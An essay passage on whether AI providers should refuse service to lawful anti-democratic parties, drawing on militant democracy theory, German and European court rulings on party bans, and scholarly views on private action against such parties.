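# Should AI providers refuse service to anti-democratic parties that remain lawful?

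## What the question is and what it assumes

Some political parties aim to weaken or abolish democracy but are still legal. They stand for election, hold seats, receive public money in many countries, and buy the same services as other organisations. Those services now include general-purpose AI models, which can draft speeches, translate leaflets, sort voter data, write code and answer constituents' letters. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable models and sell access to them. The question is whether these *frontier providers* should refuse service to lawful anti-democratic parties. *Refusal of service* here means denying or ending a customer's access because of who the customer is.

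Most of the arguments about AI companies draw on a much older debate among states about what a democracy may do to its declared opponents.

### Militant democracy

*Militant democracy* is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it. It goes back to two articles by Karl Loewenstein in the *American Political Science Review*, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* and *II* (both 1937). Loewenstein, a German scholar of Jewish descent, had left for the United States after the Nazis took power, and he wrote with the Weimar Republic in mind. He argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power, not an ideology, and that it worked only in democracies, where a movement could build its machine "under cover of fundamental rights", with free speech, seats in parliament and legal immunity for its deputies. Weimar's governments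 saw this and did very little. Their ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. Loewenstein concluded that "democracy must become militant", and he accepted that this might mean violating fundamental principles to save them.

The second article is mostly a catalogue of what European democracies had done by 1937, and an AI company could draw two different lessons from it. Loewenstein rated outlawing subversive movements as the most comprehensive and effective measure. But most of the laws on his list restricted the parties' tools, such as uniforms, private militias, weapons and by-elections staged for publicity, rather than the parties themselves. Finland let a fascist party keep contesting elections without its military trappings, and by his account it shrank into just another minor party. Czechoslovakia banned its German Nazi parties in 1933, but by May 1935 a successor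 under Konrad Henlein had won 44 seats, one fewer than the leading government party.

Some of the success stories look worse in hindsight. Loewenstein praised Estonia for preserving democracy by undemocratic methods and expected the suspension of constitutional government there to be brief. President Päts was still ruling without free party competition when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. Incumbents like to keep powers meant to defend democracy, and in the 1930s the incumbent government generally decided which groups to outlaw. Only some countries allowed an appeal to a high court.

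West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, adopted the doctrine but changed who decides. Article 21 provides for a ban on parties that, by their aims or their adherents' behaviour, seek to undermine or abolish the *free democratic basic order*. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may declare a party unconstitutional, and until it does so the state may not treat the party as banned, a protection lawyers call the *party privilege*. In *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the court limited the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Dignity includes equality before the law, democracy requires that all citizens can take an equal part in forming political opinion, and the rule of law means that independent courts can check public authority and that the state alone may use force. A party can campaign to leave the European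 Union, close the borders to new immigrants or halve the welfare budget without attacking any of these principles, even if its opponents detest the programme.

The political theorist Benjamin Schupmann counts three constitutional features of militant democracy: provisions that no majority can amend, limits on political rights, and a constitutional court with final authority. Germany's Basic Law has all three. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, notes that the model has shaped thinking well beyond Germany and argues that it rests on a kind of conservatism that can itself damage democracy.

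The United States has no procedure for banning a party. Its courts protect even the advocacy of revolution unless the speaker is inciting lawless action that is imminent and likely, and the one federal statute that purported to outlaw a party, the Communist Control Act of 1954, has almost never been used. We therefore can't infer anything about an American party's aims from the fact that it is lawful, and we can infer only a little in Germany, which does have a procedure for banning parties. Most frontier providers are American companies with customers in both kinds of country, so a company-wide rule about "lawful parties" would mean different things in different places.

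### Three ways of staying lawful

A *lawful anti-democratic party* has aims that conflict with the free democratic basic order, or its equivalent elsewhere, but has not been banned by a court. Where the law allows bans, a party can end up in this position in at least three ways.

A court may examine the party and decline to ban it. In 2017, Germany's constitutional court found that the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) had anti-constitutional aims but a negligible chance of achieving them. German law allows a ban only when there are specific and weighty indications that a party could possibly achieve its aims, a condition the court calls *potentiality*. The NPD did not meet that condition, so the court did not ban it.

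A case may also fail on procedural grounds. The first attempt to ban the NPD ended in 2003 without a ruling on the party's aims, because the state had informants among the party's leaders and it was unclear whose words and actions the court would be judging.

A party may also remain lawful because nobody applies to ban it. In Germany, only the federal government and the two legislative chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can apply for a ban, as the newsroom Correctiv explains in *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) is the obvious current case. Its co-leader Alice Weidel said in late November that she expected an application in 2027, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

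After a full trial, a provider has a reasoned public finding about the party's aims, reached in proceedings where the party could defend itself. It also has an equally authoritative finding that the party is too weak to need banning, and a provider that relies on the first finding should explain why it sets aside the second. The 2017 judges wrote that indications of success were "currently" lacking, so the second finding may no longer hold if the party grows. After a procedural collapse, the provider has no finding on the merits. A party that claims to have "won" such a case is overstating the result, and so is a critic who treats the attempted ban as proof against the party.

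The fact that nobody has applied to ban a party is only weak evidence that the party is loyal to the constitution. In Correctiv's log of the German debate, the politicians who opposed or doubted a ban in the late summer of 2026 gave reasons that had little to do with the AfD's loyalty to the constitution. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the legal hurdles very high. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warned that a case could take years and still fail, and the Bavarian leader Markus Söder feared making martyrs. Others wanted proceedings as soon as possible against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing. All the bodies entitled to apply consist largely of the AfD's competitors, so people have reason to suspect their motives whether they act or not. In October the sociologist Gerald Knaus said an application was three votes short in the Bundesrat, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *Tausende bei Demos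 für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). If Knaus was right, three more votes in that chamber would have brought the AfD before a court.

In the German cases, the court firmly found anti-democratic aims in a party that had fewer than 6,000 members. It has made no such finding about the AfD, which leads the national polls and was three seats short of a majority in the state of Saxony-Anhalt before a vote on 8 December to choose the state premier, as Reuters reported in *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). A provider that acts only on judicial findings will therefore refuse the smaller party, which could do little harm, and serve the AfD, which could do a great deal if its critics are right about its aims. To avoid this, the provider must either judge a party's aims itself or rely on an *official finding short of a ban*, meaning a public body's adverse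 decision that leaves the party lawful, such as exclusion from state funding or classification as extremist.

### What a provider sells, and to whom

"Access" covers several products. A consumer account is a free or cheap subscription to a chat service, which anyone can open with an email address and perhaps a payment card. Programming access, usually called an API, lets a customer's software send text to the model, and the customer pays by volume. A party could use it to build a canvassing tool or a chatbot for its website. A business contract gives an organisation staff accounts, administrative controls and data protection terms. In a custom deployment, the provider's engineers help fit the model to the customer's documents and systems.

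The provider knows far more about its customer, and contributes far more of its own labour, as these products range from free accounts to custom deployments. It may know only an email address for a free account, while its staff meet with the client for a custom deployment. Complicity is therefore easier to allege, and refusal easier to carry out, for custom deployments. Between these cases, software firms and cloud platforms resell access to models, so a party that uses a campaign agency's tools may never appear in the provider's customer records.

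Refusal could apply to different customers as well as different products. The party organisation is the simplest case. In Germany, its parliamentary group is a legally separate, publicly funded body that does the work voters elected it to do, so refusing it service impedes the legislature as well as the party. A party member is a private person who may want help with something unrelated to politics, such as a tax return. Because the ballot is secret, a provider could exclude the party's voters only by guessing at their politics.

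A government that the party leads is the hardest customer to classify. If the party has anti-democratic aims, governing gives it police forces and ministries with which to pursue them. But the same government also runs schools, pays benefits and answers to residents, most of whom may have voted for someone else. The previous administration may also have signed the AI contract in question. This could soon become a real procurement question in Saxony-Anhalt.

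### Degrees of restriction

A provider that decides to act can choose from a range of measures. The mildest is to limit campaign uses, for example by forbidding automated messages that pose as individual citizens or fabricated recordings of opponents. Providers already have election rules of roughly this sort. Limits that apply to all parties alike are a *use-based rule*, one that forbids certain uses to every customer. Limiting only the parties on a list already discriminates by identity, though to a small degree.

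A provider could go further and withhold custom support, so that the party can buy the standard product but gets no help from the provider's engineers. Declining a business contract hurts the party more, though perhaps not as intended, because staff may move to personal accounts and put any data they hold on citizens through a service with fewer controls. Closing the party's accounts takes away everything it holds in its own name, including the access its own tools need to run.

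Excluding members is the harshest measure, and it differs in kind because it penalises individuals for their affiliation and extends to uses that have nothing to do with politics. To enforce it, a provider would need a membership list or would have to infer people's politics from their conversations, and European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. The precedent is also uncomfortable, as Loewenstein recorded that the laws of the 1930s generally accepted guilt by association, even without proof that a member knew the organisation's purpose.

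These measures differ from a model declining a request. A model that declines to write five hundred fake letters to a newspaper is responding to the content of that request. It should respond the same way to a liberal party or a fascist one, and the user can still ask it for other things. Refusing service to a party blocks even harmless uses, such as the treasurer checking a column of membership fees, before anyone makes a request. Misuse can also end in a loss of service, as when a provider closes an account after repeated attempts to make fake letters, but the grounds are different. The provider would have closed any customer's account for that conduct, and the customer could have kept it by behaving differently, whereas a party refused for its aims would have to abandon them to get service.

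### What the question takes for granted

The case for any of these restrictions assumes that a frontier model gives a party something it could not get as easily elsewhere. Rival providers make that assumption less certain, and so do *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission.

The question also assumes that a company may do what the state may not. The party privilege binds public authorities. Constitutional rights affect private firms only indirectly, through the way courts interpret contract law and other private law. German lawyers call this the *indirect effect of fundamental rights*. How much legal freedom it leaves a provider is not obvious.

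The least examined assumption is that a company has standing to defend democracy. Loewenstein wrote about parliaments passing statutes. Even Czechoslovakia's act of 1933, which he admired for its severity, left the final decision on dissolving a party to the Supreme Administrative Tribunal. No legislature passes a provider's terms of service, and the provider may also serve the party's competitors.

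There are four positions in this debate. The first is that providers should refuse service to lawful anti-democratic parties, because a company need not provide its most powerful tools to people who would end the freedoms it depends on. The second is that providers should serve every lawful party on equal terms and let courts decide whether to exclude any. The third is that providers should restrict harmful uses for all customers, whoever they are. The fourth is that providers should base restrictions on official findings short of a ban, so that a public body rather than the company judges the party.

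## How courts decide whether a party is dangerous enough to ban

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on the merits of three applications to ban a party. It banned the Socialist Reich Party, an heir to the Nazi party, in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956, and declined to ban the NPD in 2017. The wording of Article 21(2) of the Basic Law was the same in all three cases, but the court changed its interpretation of the verb "seeks". The article makes a party unconstitutional if it "seeks" to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, and in 2017 the court held that a party with no chance of succeeding does not "seek" this in the required sense.

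### The German test, step by step

The judges first consider what the party attacks. The protected order consists of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, which is narrower than the set of principles that the Basic Law protects from amendment. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) and the reasons that follow them leave out federalism and the republic, because a centralised state or a constitutional monarchy can also be a free democracy. A party may therefore campaign to dissolve the German states or bring back a king, even though no parliament could lawfully do either. It may also seek to replace parliament with referendums, but it may not disparage parliament in order to set up a one-party state.

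Earlier decisions had produced a longer list, which included the separation of powers and a multi-party system. Schuldt, in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* (2018), argues that the court cut the list to three principles to align with the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which lets parties campaign against the existing structure of a state so long as they do not harm democracy itself. The shorter list helps parties with unusual constitutional ideas, but an attack on any one of the three principles is still enough, even if the party professes loyalty to the other two.

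The court then asks whether the party wants to abolish or undermine that order. To "abolish" it means to remove at least one of the three principles or to replace the order with another system of government. To "undermine" it, the party's programme need only pose a noticeable threat to one of the principles. The NPD argued that "undermine" had entered the Basic Law through an editing mistake and had no legal force. The judges disagreed and held that the word covers, for example, a party that works to suspend the present constitution without a clear idea of what should replace it.

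The judges then decide whose words and actions to attribute to the party. To find its real aims, not only its stated ones, they read speeches, training material and party newspapers as well as the programme. The statements and actions of leading officials generally count as the party's own. An ordinary member's actions count only if they happened in a political context and the party approved or tolerated them. The actions of a supporter who never joined count only if the party influenced or endorsed them. Speeches in parliament also count, although deputies normally have immunity for them.

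These rules matter most when there has been violence. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, brought the second NPD case. It pointed to 1,031 offences against asylum seekers' homes in 2015, 177 of them violent, and argued that the NPD had helped to create the climate for them. The court refused to attribute crimes to a party on that basis. It required evidence of material or organisational help, personal links to the perpetrators, or the involvement of members. After it excluded attacks by unknown people and riots that merely followed NPD rallies, 20 offences over more than ten years remained, most of them scuffles on the edges of political events.

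To be banned, a party must also act on its anti-constitutional aims. The court requires systematic action that amounts to a "qualified preparation" for undermining or abolishing the constitutional order. The action need not be criminal, and leaflets, rallies and election campaigns can be enough. The NPD met this condition. It had branches across the country and a declared strategy of fighting for minds, for the streets, for the parliaments and for leadership of the wider far right, and in 2015 it held 192 events that drew 23,000 people in all.

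The last condition is potentiality, the possibility of success that the NPD lacked. The judges don't ask for proof that success is likely, and they don't require any danger to exist already, because they regard a ban as a preventive measure. They make an overall assessment from several kinds of fact:

- the party's membership, whether it is rising or falling, and its organisation, money and ability to campaign
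- its election results, publications and allies
- the public offices and seats it holds
- the methods it uses

The court gave these no weights and set no thresholds.

If a party uses force for its political ends, the judges treat this as a strong indication that it may succeed. They do the same if the party creates an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely to stop people taking part in politics freely and equally, even if only in a few places. That effect must be objectively likely, so it is not enough that residents feel threatened. A party with very little support can therefore still be banned if it terrorises a handful of towns.

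If a party meets every condition, the court must ban it. The court reads Article 21(2) as leaving no room for proportionality, so it cannot consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, points out that this is unusual, since proportionality applies throughout the rest of German constitutional law. The judges can therefore take a party's weakness into account only when they assess its potentiality.

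### The Communist Party ban of 1956

In 1951, the West German government applied to ban both the Communist Party (KPD) and the Socialist Reich Party. The court took more than four years to decide the KPD case, and the party's vote collapsed in the meantime. When the judges announced the ban in August 1956, the KPD sat in only two state parliaments, Bremen and Lower Saxony. The ban dissolved the party, took away its seats and assets, and made it a crime to set up a substitute. The judges confiscated the assets although they had considered that a communist party might have to be readmitted if Germany reunified.

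This weakness did not matter in law. According to Molier and Rijpkema's *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), the court held in 1956 that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. It did require the party to have a programme permanently directed at fighting the free democratic basic order, and what the judges called an actively combative and aggressive attitude.

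The court left the government to decide whether West Germany needed the ban. When he announced the verdict, the presiding judge said that applying for a ban was a matter of political discretion for the government and that the court could not consider political expediency (Federal Constitutional Court, 1956). In 2017 the court made part of that question a legal one. The government or parliament still decides whether to apply, but the court must now be satisfied that there is a danger to prevent.

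A party could tell from its own programme and behaviour whether it was legal under the 1956 reading, whereas the 2017 reading means it can become bannable just by winning votes. However, the 1956 reading is hard to reconcile with a principle both courts accepted, that the state may ban organisations but not opinions. If an organisation has no prospect of achieving anything, it is not obvious what a ban suppresses apart from its opinions.

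The KPD challenged its ban in Strasbourg and lost in 1957. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, did not examine whether the ban had been necessary. It applied Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which stops people from relying on Convention rights to destroy them. Molier and Rijpkema cite Dutch research suggesting that this use of Article 17 might not work today.

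### The case that collapsed over informants

In early 2001 Germany's federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each applied to ban the NPD. In January 2002 the judges learned that an NPD official whom the applications quoted several times was an informant for a state domestic intelligence office. The applicants then admitted that the party's leadership included other informants. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003), informants made up less than 15% of the leadership on each of three dates the court examined, and each state branch had an average of one or two in its leadership. The authorities kept one informant in the federal leadership until long after the court had received all three applications.

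Three of the seven judges thought that this made a lawful trial impossible. They believed that the presence of people with obligations to both sides weakened the party's defence, even if no one had passed on its legal strategy. They also considered the evidence tainted, because the applicants had relied on statements by people who worked for the state without disclosing that they did. The other four judges saw no sign that the state had steered the party. They wanted to continue the case, investigate the informants' role in a hearing and weigh any unfairness against the danger that the NPD posed.

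The four judges who wanted to continue were a majority, but German law requires two thirds of the full panel, six judges out of eight, for any decision to a party's disadvantage in a ban case. The court counted a refusal to stop the proceedings as such a decision, so it stopped them. It stressed that this was a procedural decision and that neither group's legal views were binding. The three judges who saw an obstacle added that the applicants could try again without new facts.

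The exposure of the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi cell that had murdered immigrants for years, revived the demand for a ban, and the Bundesrat applied again in December 2013. This time it had to persuade the court that the authorities had withdrawn their informants from the NPD's leadership before announcing the application. The judges accepted written assurances from interior ministers and others. They also ruled that in future cases the state may not have informants at executive level while proceedings are running, or base its application essentially on material that informants played a crucial part in writing. An applicant therefore has to build its case largely from what the party says and does in the open, and has to give up its best source of information about the leadership when it most wants evidence.

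### Why the NPD survived in 2017

The judges unanimously found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, in which everyone outside that people would lose most of their rights. The party's programme called for returning foreigners to their home countries and described integration as genocide. The party glorified leading Nazis and borrowed their vocabulary, songs and symbols.

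But the party was failing. It had 28,000 members in 1969 and fewer than 6,000 at the time of the judgment. It took 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election. In more than fifty years it had never established itself permanently in a state parliament. It entered Saxony's parliament in 2004 with 9.2% of the vote and lost its seats ten years later with 4.9%. In Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania its share fell from 7.3% in 2006 to 3.0% in 2016. Its only seat above local level was in the European Parliament. It held about 350 of more than 200,000 local council seats nationwide, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments would form a coalition with it or cooperate with it even occasionally.

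The Bundesrat argued that national figures were the wrong measure, since the NPD was strong in particular places in the east. The judges looked at those places and found that the party had won up to 27.2% of the vote in some municipalities, but most of these were so small that it did not gain a single council seat there. In Anklam, which the Bundesrat described as a zone of NPD dominance, the party held two of 25 seats and several local initiatives opposed it. The only place they found with a far-right majority was the tiny village of Jamel, which they treated as an exception.

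The NPD did not make up for this on the streets either. It campaigned against asylum seekers behind neutral-sounding citizens' groups, with some success, but people stayed away once they knew who was in charge. In Schneeberg, the first three in a series of torchlit marches each drew more than 1,500 people. The NPD more openly helped organise the fourth, and about 250 came, most of them from the party and its circle. Witnesses described an isolated party with internal quarrels, money problems and a declining ability to campaign. Schuldt suggests that the party was weak partly because the AfD had begun to attract its voters.

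The judges refused to make the state pay the NPD's legal costs because potentiality was the only requirement for a ban that the party did not meet. A critic could say that they excused the party for its incompetence, but Theil argues that Germany's democracy is now stable enough to tolerate a minority of radicals and should fight them politically. The court added that intimidation below the threshold for a ban is a matter for the police and the criminal courts.

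### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights reviews national party bans when the banned party complains. It asks whether the ban was "necessary in a democratic society", as Article 11 of the Convention requires of any restriction on freedom of association. In *Yazar v Turkey* (2002) the court held that a party may campaign to change a country's law or constitution if its means are legal and democratic and the change it proposes is compatible with fundamental democratic principles. A party that fails either condition may lose the Convention's protection.

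The leading case on peaceful parties with anti-democratic aims is *Refah Partisi v Turkey* (2003). Refah, the Islamist Welfare Party, was leading a coalition government when Turkey's prosecutors applied to dissolve it. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved the party in 1998, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision. The European court considered whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' and members' statements could be attributed to the party as a whole, and whether those statements showed clearly that the party wanted an undemocratic society.

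The judges found the danger imminent because of Refah's strength. According to Schuldt, they had evidence that the party had won about 22% of the vote in the general election, 35% in local elections and 158 seats in parliament, and a poll suggesting that it might win 67% at the next general election. They concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing alone, without having to compromise with coalition partners. They did not fault the Turkish courts for waiting until the danger was real, or for acting before Refah had begun to carry out its programme. By the time they ruled, former Refah politicians were back in government, having founded a new party, the AKP, and won the election of November 2002.

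In *Herri Batasuna v Spain* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the Spanish Supreme Court's dissolution of two Basque separatist parties linked to the armed group ETA. It based its decision on the parties' conduct, including their refusal to condemn ETA's attacks, which it found incompatible with democracy. It did not ask whether they had any prospect of taking power. But the court found bans disproportionate in two Turkish cases in which individual members had endorsed violence on a few occasions. In one of those, a 2016 ruling on the Kurdish party DTP, it noted that the party as a whole was committed to peaceful solutions and that Turkey could have cut its state funding instead.

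*Vona v Hungary* (2013), often cited alongside these cases, concerned an association rather than a party. Its chair, Gábor Vona, also led the far-right party Jobbik, and its movement, the Hungarian Guard, marched in uniform through villages with many Roma residents. Hungarian courts dissolved the association and the movement. The Strasbourg judges upheld this because the marches were paramilitary and intimidating, and they accepted that the state could act before anyone was attacked. They also indicated that they would have scrutinized the dissolution of a political party more strictly. Jobbik remained legal and entered parliament in 2010. The reasoning resembles what the German court later wrote about an atmosphere of fear, and the judgment is a precedent for dissolving a movement's uniformed wing while leaving its party legal.

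### A refusal for want of proof

In April 2019, Slovakia's Supreme Court refused to dissolve Marian Kotleba's far-right People's Party Our Slovakia because, in its view, the prosecutor general had not supplied enough evidence. The prosecutor had applied for the ban in 2017, arguing that the party threatened the democratic order. The party had won about 8% of the vote and 14 of the 150 seats in parliament in 2016. The same court had dissolved an earlier party of Kotleba's in 2006.

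The German judges were sure of the NPD's aims but thought the party too weak to achieve them. The Slovak party had a significant presence in parliament, but the judges found the case against it unproven. Both parties remained lawful, so their legal status alone doesn't show which had the worse programme or which was more dangerous.

### Too small to ban, then too large

The most common objection to potentiality is that it may delay a ban until it is too late. While a party is weak, an application to ban it fails because the party has no prospect of achieving its aims. By the time it has that prospect, it may have millions of voters, seats in every parliament and perhaps ministers, and a ban may be impossible to enforce or may do more damage than the party would.

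In a passage that Molier and Rijpkema quote in German, the German judges reasoned that if the law made them wait for a specific danger, a ban might become available only when the party was already too strong for the state to enforce it. They therefore required only that the party's success be possible, not probable. In principle, this leaves a period when a party is strong enough to ban but weak enough for the ban to work. The dispute is about how long that period lasts and whether anyone can act within it.

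Molier and Rijpkema distinguish two reasons for not banning a party. The party may not yet be able to do serious harm, or the ban may itself do harm, for instance by driving supporters underground or towards violence. Both reasons count against waiting until the party is in government, but before then they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an anti-democratic party has 15 of the 100 seats in parliament and no prospect of joining a coalition. Someone concerned only with the risk to democracy would wait, while someone concerned with the side effects might think it already too late for a ban, because the party has a large following that could resist.

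The German court's test covers only the risk to democracy, so the objection is right to that extent. As a party grows, the judges become more willing to ban it, but the test doesn't account for the growing side effects of a ban. The judges can't correct for this later, because they have ruled out a separate proportionality test. Only the politicians who decide whether to apply for a ban can weigh its side effects, and they are also the party's competitors. The lawyer Jörn Ipsen, whom Molier and Rijpkema cite, warns that a late application will look like an attempt to get rid of unwelcome rivals.

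Coalitions make the timing even harder. In 2017 the judges counted the other parties' refusal to work with the NPD as evidence that it could not succeed. The same reasoning might protect a much larger party, as long as the others refuse to govern with it. Molier and Rijpkema raise this case and find no answer to it in the judgment. If the reasoning did protect such a party, the assessment could change overnight when a single rival agreed to a coalition, but a ban takes much longer. The second NPD case took three years from application to judgment and the KPD case more than four, although the court decided the Socialist Reich Party case in about a year.

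There are three answers to the objection. The strongest is that a party that uses force or intimidation can't rely on its size to avoid a ban, so the gap exists only for parties that keep to peaceful methods. The second is that no party becomes too large to ban under German law, and Refah was dissolved while it was the largest party in parliament. But the AKP's victory four years later suggests that banning a party that large may achieve little. Molier and Rijpkema's own answer is that parties now enjoy more protection than they did in the 1950s, and that the lack of an exact moment for a ban is worth accepting in return. This supports the test's fairness to parties, but it doesn't show that courts using it will ban a dangerous one in time.

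Schuldt raises a deeper problem, taken from the legal scholar Jure Vidmar's comment on Refah. The threat became imminent because people voted for the party. Under any test that measures danger by support, a party counts as most dangerous when its claim to speak for the people is strongest. To avoid this, a court has to go back to the 1956 rule and ban parties for their programmes, however few people support them.

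### Whether the German standard falls short of the European one

Schuldt welcomes the German Constitutional Court's potentiality test as a step towards the European Court of Human Rights' approach, and believes European influence is the reason the NPD still exists. But he thinks the German court did not go far enough. The European standard requires a "sufficiently imminent" risk, while the German standard requires only a possible one. He thinks a German ban on a party that was merely capable of success could violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

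The Federal Constitutional Court had tried to head this off by arguing that the Strasbourg court accepts preventive bans and leaves states some room to choose the moment. It noted that the Strasbourg judges had upheld the Spanish bans without regard to the parties' size, and it cited the experience of Weimar as a reason for Germany to act early. Schuldt rejects each of these points. He finds it incomprehensible that a risk could be imminent when the party's success is not. He says the Spanish parties lost because of their links to terrorism, so the judges did not need to consider their strength. He also doubts that Weimar can carry so much weight after so long, particularly as the Strasbourg judges held in a Romanian case that a history of dictatorship could not by itself justify restricting a party.

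Schuldt is convincing about the Spanish cases. *Herri Batasuna* is about parties tied to violence and offers little guidance on peaceful ones. Imminence is less clear, since by his own account Refah is the only party that the Strasbourg judges have ever considered an imminent risk because of its political power. One case that a very strong party lost doesn't show how weak a party can be before banning it becomes unlawful. The judges mentioned the risk of intervening too early, but they didn't say that Turkey had acted at the earliest permissible moment.

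German scholars have criticised the court from opposite sides. Thorsten Kingreen thinks it should have adopted the Strasbourg wording, and argues that by demanding specific indications it has in effect required a concrete danger, despite saying otherwise. Ipsen thinks the court gave way to Strasbourg too easily, since the threats to democracy in several European countries would probably make the Strasbourg judges more lenient towards German bans. Because the court did not ban the NPD, no one could challenge the new standard in Strasbourg, and whether it would survive there will stay open until Germany bans a party under it. The question matters most for parties of middling strength, since one as weak as the NPD escapes a ban under both tests and one as strong as Refah would probably be banned under both.

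### The same programme at 1% and at 40%

A hypothetical party's programme would take the vote away from naturalised citizens and put the courts under government control. Its leaders repeat these aims in speeches, and it campaigns for them peacefully all year round. In one version of the example it wins 1% of the vote in every German state, and in the other it wins 40% in a single state.

Most of the German test gives the same result for both parties. The programme attacks equality, democracy and judicial independence. It comes from the party's own leaders, so it is easy to attribute to the party, and the steady campaigning amounts to systematic action. Under the 1956 rule, the court would ban both parties regardless of how many people had voted for them.

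Under the 2017 rule, the party with 1% of the vote stays legal. It has no seats, because German parliaments generally exclude parties below 5%, and it has nothing to offer a coalition partner, so the judges would reason much as they did about the NPD. But they could ban it, even with the same 1%, if its stewards began threatening opponents in a few small towns until people there stopped running for the council.

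The party with 40% is close to power in its state. Votes for parties below the 5% threshold don't count towards seats, so if those parties win a fifth of the total, 40% of the vote is half of the seats. A state government runs the police and the schools, appoints officials and judges, and votes in the Bundesrat. It cannot amend the Basic Law, and federal courts could strike down a state law that took away the right to vote. A defender of the party would therefore say that its aims are out of reach. Supporters of a ban would reply that the court requires success only to be possible, not probable, that the article covers undermining the democratic order as well as abolishing it, and that the judges were prepared to treat the suppression of equal participation in limited areas as enough. The second argument seems better, but no court has decided such a case. In 2017 the judges found that the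 NPD had no real power even in towns where it was strong, so they never had to say how much regional power would be enough.

The percentages can also mislead. In a state with one fortieth of Germany's voters, 40% of the vote is 1% of the national vote. Two parties with the same programme and the same number of voters can therefore be treated differently, with only one judged dangerous enough to ban, depending on where those voters live. The party with concentrated support would have a better argument against a ban at the European Court of Human Rights than at Germany's Constitutional Court. Refah was on the way to governing a whole country alone, and a state government under federal supervision has much less power.

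The AfD is about this size in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, but no court has ruled that its programme resembles the invented party's.

### What a refusal to ban settles

When a court refuses to ban a party, the party remains lawful and keeps its name, assets and seats. In Germany it also keeps the party privilege, so a town may not deny it a municipal hall that other parties can hire. What else the ruling implies depends on the court's reasons.

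German lawyers now distinguish a party that is hostile to the constitution (*verfassungsfeindlich*) from one that is unconstitutional and therefore banned (*verfassungswidrig*). The 2017 judgment put the NPD in the first group, while the 2003 decision had not classified it. The Slovak decision established only that one prosecutor's evidence had not proved the case.

The judges who ruled on the NPD in 2017 wrote that its record did not "(yet)" show a basic tendency to violence. They judged its prospects from membership lists, budgets and attendance figures, all of which could change. They also weighed its ability to campaign, and supporters of refusing service argue that AI could supply what the party lacked there.

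The judges also decided only whether to impose the heaviest sanction available. They noted that the constitution then allowed nothing milder and that parliament was free to change this. Parliament did so within months, allowing the court to exclude hostile parties from state funding even if they had no prospect of success. The judges did not have to consider what a private company might do, and their reasons do not establish either that a company must treat the NPD like any other customer or that it may refuse to.

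## The case for refusing service

Supporters of refusal can accept the German judges' reasoning that the NPD was too weak to ban and still think that no company should have to help it. The bar for a ban is high because a ban destroys a party. A party that a supplier turns away keeps its name, candidates and place on the ballot, and it can look for another supplier.

### Private defenders of democracy

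The fullest defence of private action against lawful parties is Olsen's *Citizens' Actions against Non-liberal-democratic Parties* (2022). Olsen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, argues that what citizens may do depends on how close a party is to power. While the party is a significant force but still in opposition, as he thought was the case in Germany and France, citizens must obey the law but may use their own rights to put it under pressure. They may shame its donors, boycott the businesses that rent it conference halls, and use their freedom of association to keep its members out of important social settings. One reason he gives for starting early is that, in research he cites, parties with illiberal views that won power moved their countries towards autocracy in four cases out of five.

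A hall owner who cancels a booking under this kind of pressure does much the same as a provider that closes an account. But Olsen's argument is about citizens, meaning individuals, loosely organised groups, social movements and NGOs, and a frontier provider is none of these. The same gap appears in *Who Defends Democracy and On What Grounds?* (Blog of the APA, 2026) by the political theorist Anthoula Malkopoulou. She argues that civil society usually defends democracy less coercively than the state, and that its members have weaker obligations to uphold democratic principles than public officials do. Her examples are journalists, ordinary citizens and above all academics. Both points are less convincing for a company that can cut off a customer everywhere at once.

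Other writers come closer to the question by discussing social media companies. Holm, in *The Role of Social Media Companies in Democratic Self-Defence Regimes*, analyses the platforms as increasingly important actors in defending democracy through the rules they set for users. Netanel, in *Applying Militant Democracy*, uses the doctrine to argue for state regulation of those companies. None of these writers is concerned with companies that sell AI models, so anyone who wants providers to refuse a party has to extend arguments made about other institutions.

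The main theoretical objection to refusal comes from Müller's (2019) criticism, in *Militant Democracy and Its Critics*, of what he calls vigilante militant democracy. A constitutional court stands apart from party competition, and Müller finds it hard to see how private individuals could be as constrained or as accountable. He concludes that they should generally press the state to act rather than take "short cuts" to restricting other citizens' rights. But he says that civil society can oppose a party without restricting anyone's rights, and that this is not militant democracy in the strict sense. His objection therefore applies to refusal only if a party has a right to a frontier model, or needs one so badly that losing it has the same effect as losing a right. If a party can campaign perfectly well without one, a provider that refuses it service restricts its rights no more than a printer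 who turns down a job.

In *Democratic Self-Defense*, Haupt (2025) argues that, for social media, militant democracy and fundamental rights that bind private actors are each undesirable without the other. If the same holds for AI, a provider could fairly refuse service to a political party only where the party could invoke its own rights against the provider.

### Popper's conditions

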